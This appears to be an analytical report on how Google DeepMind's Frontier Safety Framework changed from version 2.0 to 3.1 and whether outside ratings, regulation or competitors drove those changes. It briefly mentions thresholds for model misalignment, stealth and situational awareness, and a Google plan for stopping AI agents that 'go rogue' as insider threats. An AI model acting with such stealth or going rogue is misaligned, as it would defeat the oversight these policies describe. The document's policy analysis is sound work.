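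Google's largest loss in the published marks is in risk modelling, which isn't among SaferAI's five changes. A likely cause is that the new CBRN threshold refers to "reference scenarios" that Google hasn't published, while the old one gave some idea of what the attack would involve. SaferAI may also have marked similar text more strictly the second time.

In version 3.0, Google added manipulation, a risk it had previously left out, but became less precise about the risks it already covered. SaferAI's weights make these changes roughly equal, so the total stayed the same. Version 3.0 is better for someone worried that Google would overlook manipulation, but version 2.0 is better for someone who wants to be able to show that Google broke a promise.

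### What version 3.1 changed

Version 3.1 came out in April 2026, four months after SaferAI published the marks for version 3.0. It ends with a log of six changes. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) classes three as substantive and three as editorial. The substantive changes are the Tracked Capability Level (TCL) for CBRN risks, the merger of misalignment with ML R&D, and the higher security level for misuse risks (SL2+). The editorial changes are a fuller account of the risk management process, a description of internal governance, and a glossary.

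The process now has five explicit steps. Most of them were already in version 3.0, but the new order makes it easier to see which assessment leads to which decision.

The governance section is a single paragraph that names no committee or executive. Two months earlier, in a February report on its AI responsibility work, Google (2026) said that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. It also described an AGI Futures Council made up of Google's senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, its parent company. Version 3.1 mentions neither body, so Google would get no credit for them under SaferAI's method. The two bodies also only partly answer FLI's question about which body could stop a release without executives' agreement, because the council includes executives and the forum would qualify only if executives couldn't overrule it.

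A change log is useful to outsiders, and Stelling and colleagues recommend them. But Google's log gives a reason for only one change, the higher security level. Version 2.0 had no such log, yet its footnotes explained why Google had removed its separate autonomy threshold and why it had extended safety cases to every CCL. The new log also fails to mention several changes that affect what Google has promised:

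- **Yearly updates:** Google had promised to update the framework at least once a year. Now it promises only to review it.
- **Testing later versions of a model:** version 3.0 required a new risk assessment whenever a model gained meaningful new capabilities. Version 3.1 requires one only if Google also believes the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.
- **Misalignment levels:** version 3.1 has no equivalent of the second, more dangerous level in version 3.0.
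- **Choice of safeguards:** Google now says it may decide on specific safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold.
- **Accepting a risk:** version 3.0 gave its conditions for accepting a model's risk as examples. Version 3.1 removed the words "for example", so they now read as requirements.

The last change makes the framework firmer, and the other four give Google more freedom. Removing the second misalignment level could also lower Google's score, because SaferAI had praised the company as the only one with tiered thresholds for that risk.

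Google partly fixed one of the five weaknesses that SaferAI found in version 3.0, the one about monitoring. In version 3.1, the company says it will try to learn from incidents after release and may use them to revise its safety cases. The CCL definitions are unchanged, Google can still take competitors' safeguards into account, and the councils remain unnamed.

### Two opinions of version 3.1

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI researcher, calls the update a "meaningful improvement". It praises the TCLs most, because they make Google assess and reduce a risk before it becomes severe, and recommends that other companies adopt similar thresholds. It also welcomes the stronger protection against insiders, at a time when more people see insider threats as a serious risk for AI companies.

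Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents to meet their legal obligations, while Google appears to have kept everything in one framework. The reviewer tentatively approves of Google's approach. With a single framework, outside raters don't have to work out which of two documents governs a decision.

The review's criticisms are mostly about missing detail. Besides the unclear line between "significant" and "severe" CBRN harm, the reviewer objects that the stealth and situational awareness TCL is too vague for readers to tell which tests would show that a model had reached it. The reviewer considers this TCL arguably the most important to get right. The reviewer also finds the governance section thin and outside accountability limited, and suggests that Google publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models, as Anthropic has committed to do.

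The reviewer has some connection to Google through GovAI, one of several organisations that Google thanked for input on version 2.0, although the review gives only its author's views. The criticisms are specific enough for readers to check against the framework, so this connection is a small concern.

Three months after version 3.1 came out, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lowered Google's framework grade from C+ to C. This conflicts less than it seems to with the GovAI researcher's review, which compared version 3.1 with version 3.0, while FLI's panel used a fixed standard. Both found that Google's thresholds were too vague and that it was unclear who could block a release. The largest difference is that FLI objected to Google's retreat from pausing, which happened before version 3.1 and isn't discussed in the review.

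The grade fell, but if version 3.1 is better than version 3.0, a panel that applied the same standard to both should have given it at least the same grade. In its list of Google's progress, FLI credits the framework with covering manipulation, misalignment and internal use, but Google had added manipulation and large-scale internal use in version 3.0, before the previous edition of the index. The list doesn't mention TCLs or SL2+. The lower grade is therefore better evidence that the panel's membership or priorities had changed than that the framework had got worse.

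### Developments since July 2026

Google has not released a new version of its framework since the July 2026 ratings, as far as its public list of versions shows. Rijo found that version 3.1 was still the latest on 23 September. Anthropic revises its policy more often, and lists version 3.2 from April, 3.3 from May and 3.4 from July 2026.

Google's conduct has changed more than its framework. On 30 September, it announced that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being and limit who could use it, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Two weeks later, Google described its safety and security work on the model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

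The limited release shows that Google will sometimes hold back a model for safety reasons even without a firm promise to do so, though it isn't a pause in development. FLI stopped collecting evidence in early June, so its panel couldn't count this decision or the plan for controlling AI agents that Google published later that month. Rowe (2026) reported in *New Google Framework Dubs AI Agents as 'Potential Insider Threats'* that the plan gives businesses oversight of their agents and a way to stop any that go rogue.

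The raters probably had little influence on the decision on Argon. FLI's July report lists Anthropic's Mythos among several systems that their developers considered too consequential to release without strong restrictions, so Google was following an industry practice that had begun before the report came out.

### How Google has answered the raters

Google DeepMind's fullest public reply came in July 2025, when a spokesperson told TIME that the ratings left out some of the company's safety work and some industry benchmarks. The spokesperson didn't dispute any particular mark or promise any change.

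Google has explained its revisions to the framework without mentioning the ratings. In a post, Flynn and colleagues attributed version 3.0 to work with experts in industry, academia and government, lessons from applying earlier versions, and "evolving best practices". In a note added to the same post in April 2026, Google said that TCLs will help it spot less extreme risks sooner. According to the GovAI review, version 3.1 was the only version without an announcement of its own.

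The acknowledgements in version 2.0 name some of the outside experts Google consulted privately, including METR, GovAI, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the UK AI Safety Institute. They don't name SaferAI or FLI, which graded Google in public. If both groups asked for the same change, outsiders can't tell which of them persuaded Google.

FLI has had one clear success in getting Google to engage. Hardin announced the results of the July 2025 edition for FLI under a headline critical of Google DeepMind, and Google answered both surveys that followed. No law required Google to answer, and participation counts towards the information sharing grade, so the rating is the most likely reason it did.

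### Whether the ratings caused the revisions

The dates at first seem to suggest that the ratings prompted the revisions, because every new version followed a round of ratings within a few months:

| Ratings | Next version of the framework |
|---|---|
| SaferAI, October 2024; FLI, December 2024 | 2.0, February 2025 |
| SaferAI and FLI, July 2025 | 3.0, September 2025 |
| SaferAI and FLI, December 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
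| SaferAI and FLI, July 2026 | None by late September 2026 |

But FLI publishes an index about every six months, so almost any revision would come within six months of one. Other events could explain the timing just as well. Semafor noted that Google published version 2.0 a week before an international AI summit in Paris. Google had probably started work on version 3.0 before the July 2025 ratings, because it appeared 67 days after them, a short time for a large company to draft and approve a safety policy.

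The content of the revisions is better evidence. Google added a manipulation threshold after SaferAI marked it down on coverage, and a lower tier of thresholds after SaferAI objected to single thresholds. These are the two changes that a rating is most likely to have caused. But Google also removed numbers, council names and the sentence about pausing, all of which raters wanted it to keep or strengthen. A company trying mainly to improve its scores would hardly have done that, especially since naming its committees would have taken very little effort.

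The law can explain changes in both directions. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and Google said later that month that it would sign. Version 3.0, published in September, uses terms from the Code that version 2.0 did not, including "systemic risk" and "risk acceptance criteria". "Post-market monitoring", the phrase that SaferAI criticised as vague, is also a term from the Code.

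Changes in version 3.1 also correspond to California's SB 53, which the governor signed a week after version 3.0 came out and which took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to describe how they protect model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, including by insiders; how they decide that a model has been substantially modified; and what internal governance ensures that they carry out their framework. Version 3.1 added text on all of these subjects, and a footnote cites Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53.

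The same laws make vague promises safer than precise ones, which could explain why Google added sections while making individual commitments less specific. SB 53 is a less certain explanation for version 3.0 because Google published that version before the governor signed the bill. However, the EU's rules already gave Google a similar incentive.

Others have also connected the revisions to regulation. FLI itself says Google and four other companies published or updated fuller frameworks as US and EU compliance deadlines approached. The GovAI review says the clearer process in version 3.1 shows how Google carries out some of its regulatory obligations.

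Competitors' policies are a plausible influence too, particularly on the TCLs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta already used several levels of capability or risk, and Google's footnotes cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. But SaferAI's ratings make such differences between companies more visible, so a rating could have drawn Google's attention to a competitor's practice. Stelling and colleagues also cite research showing that AI companies often respond to public evaluation when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. That makes some influence from ratings likely in general, but it doesn't show that they changed any particular sentence in Google's framework.

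These causes will become harder to separate. Stelling and colleagues note that some of their criteria resemble provisions of the EU Code, so Google could raise its SaferAI score simply by complying with the Code. The best test of the raters' own influence would be a change that they have requested and no law requires. Two examples are restoring the commitment to pause and giving a named body the power to overrule executives, neither of which Google has done.
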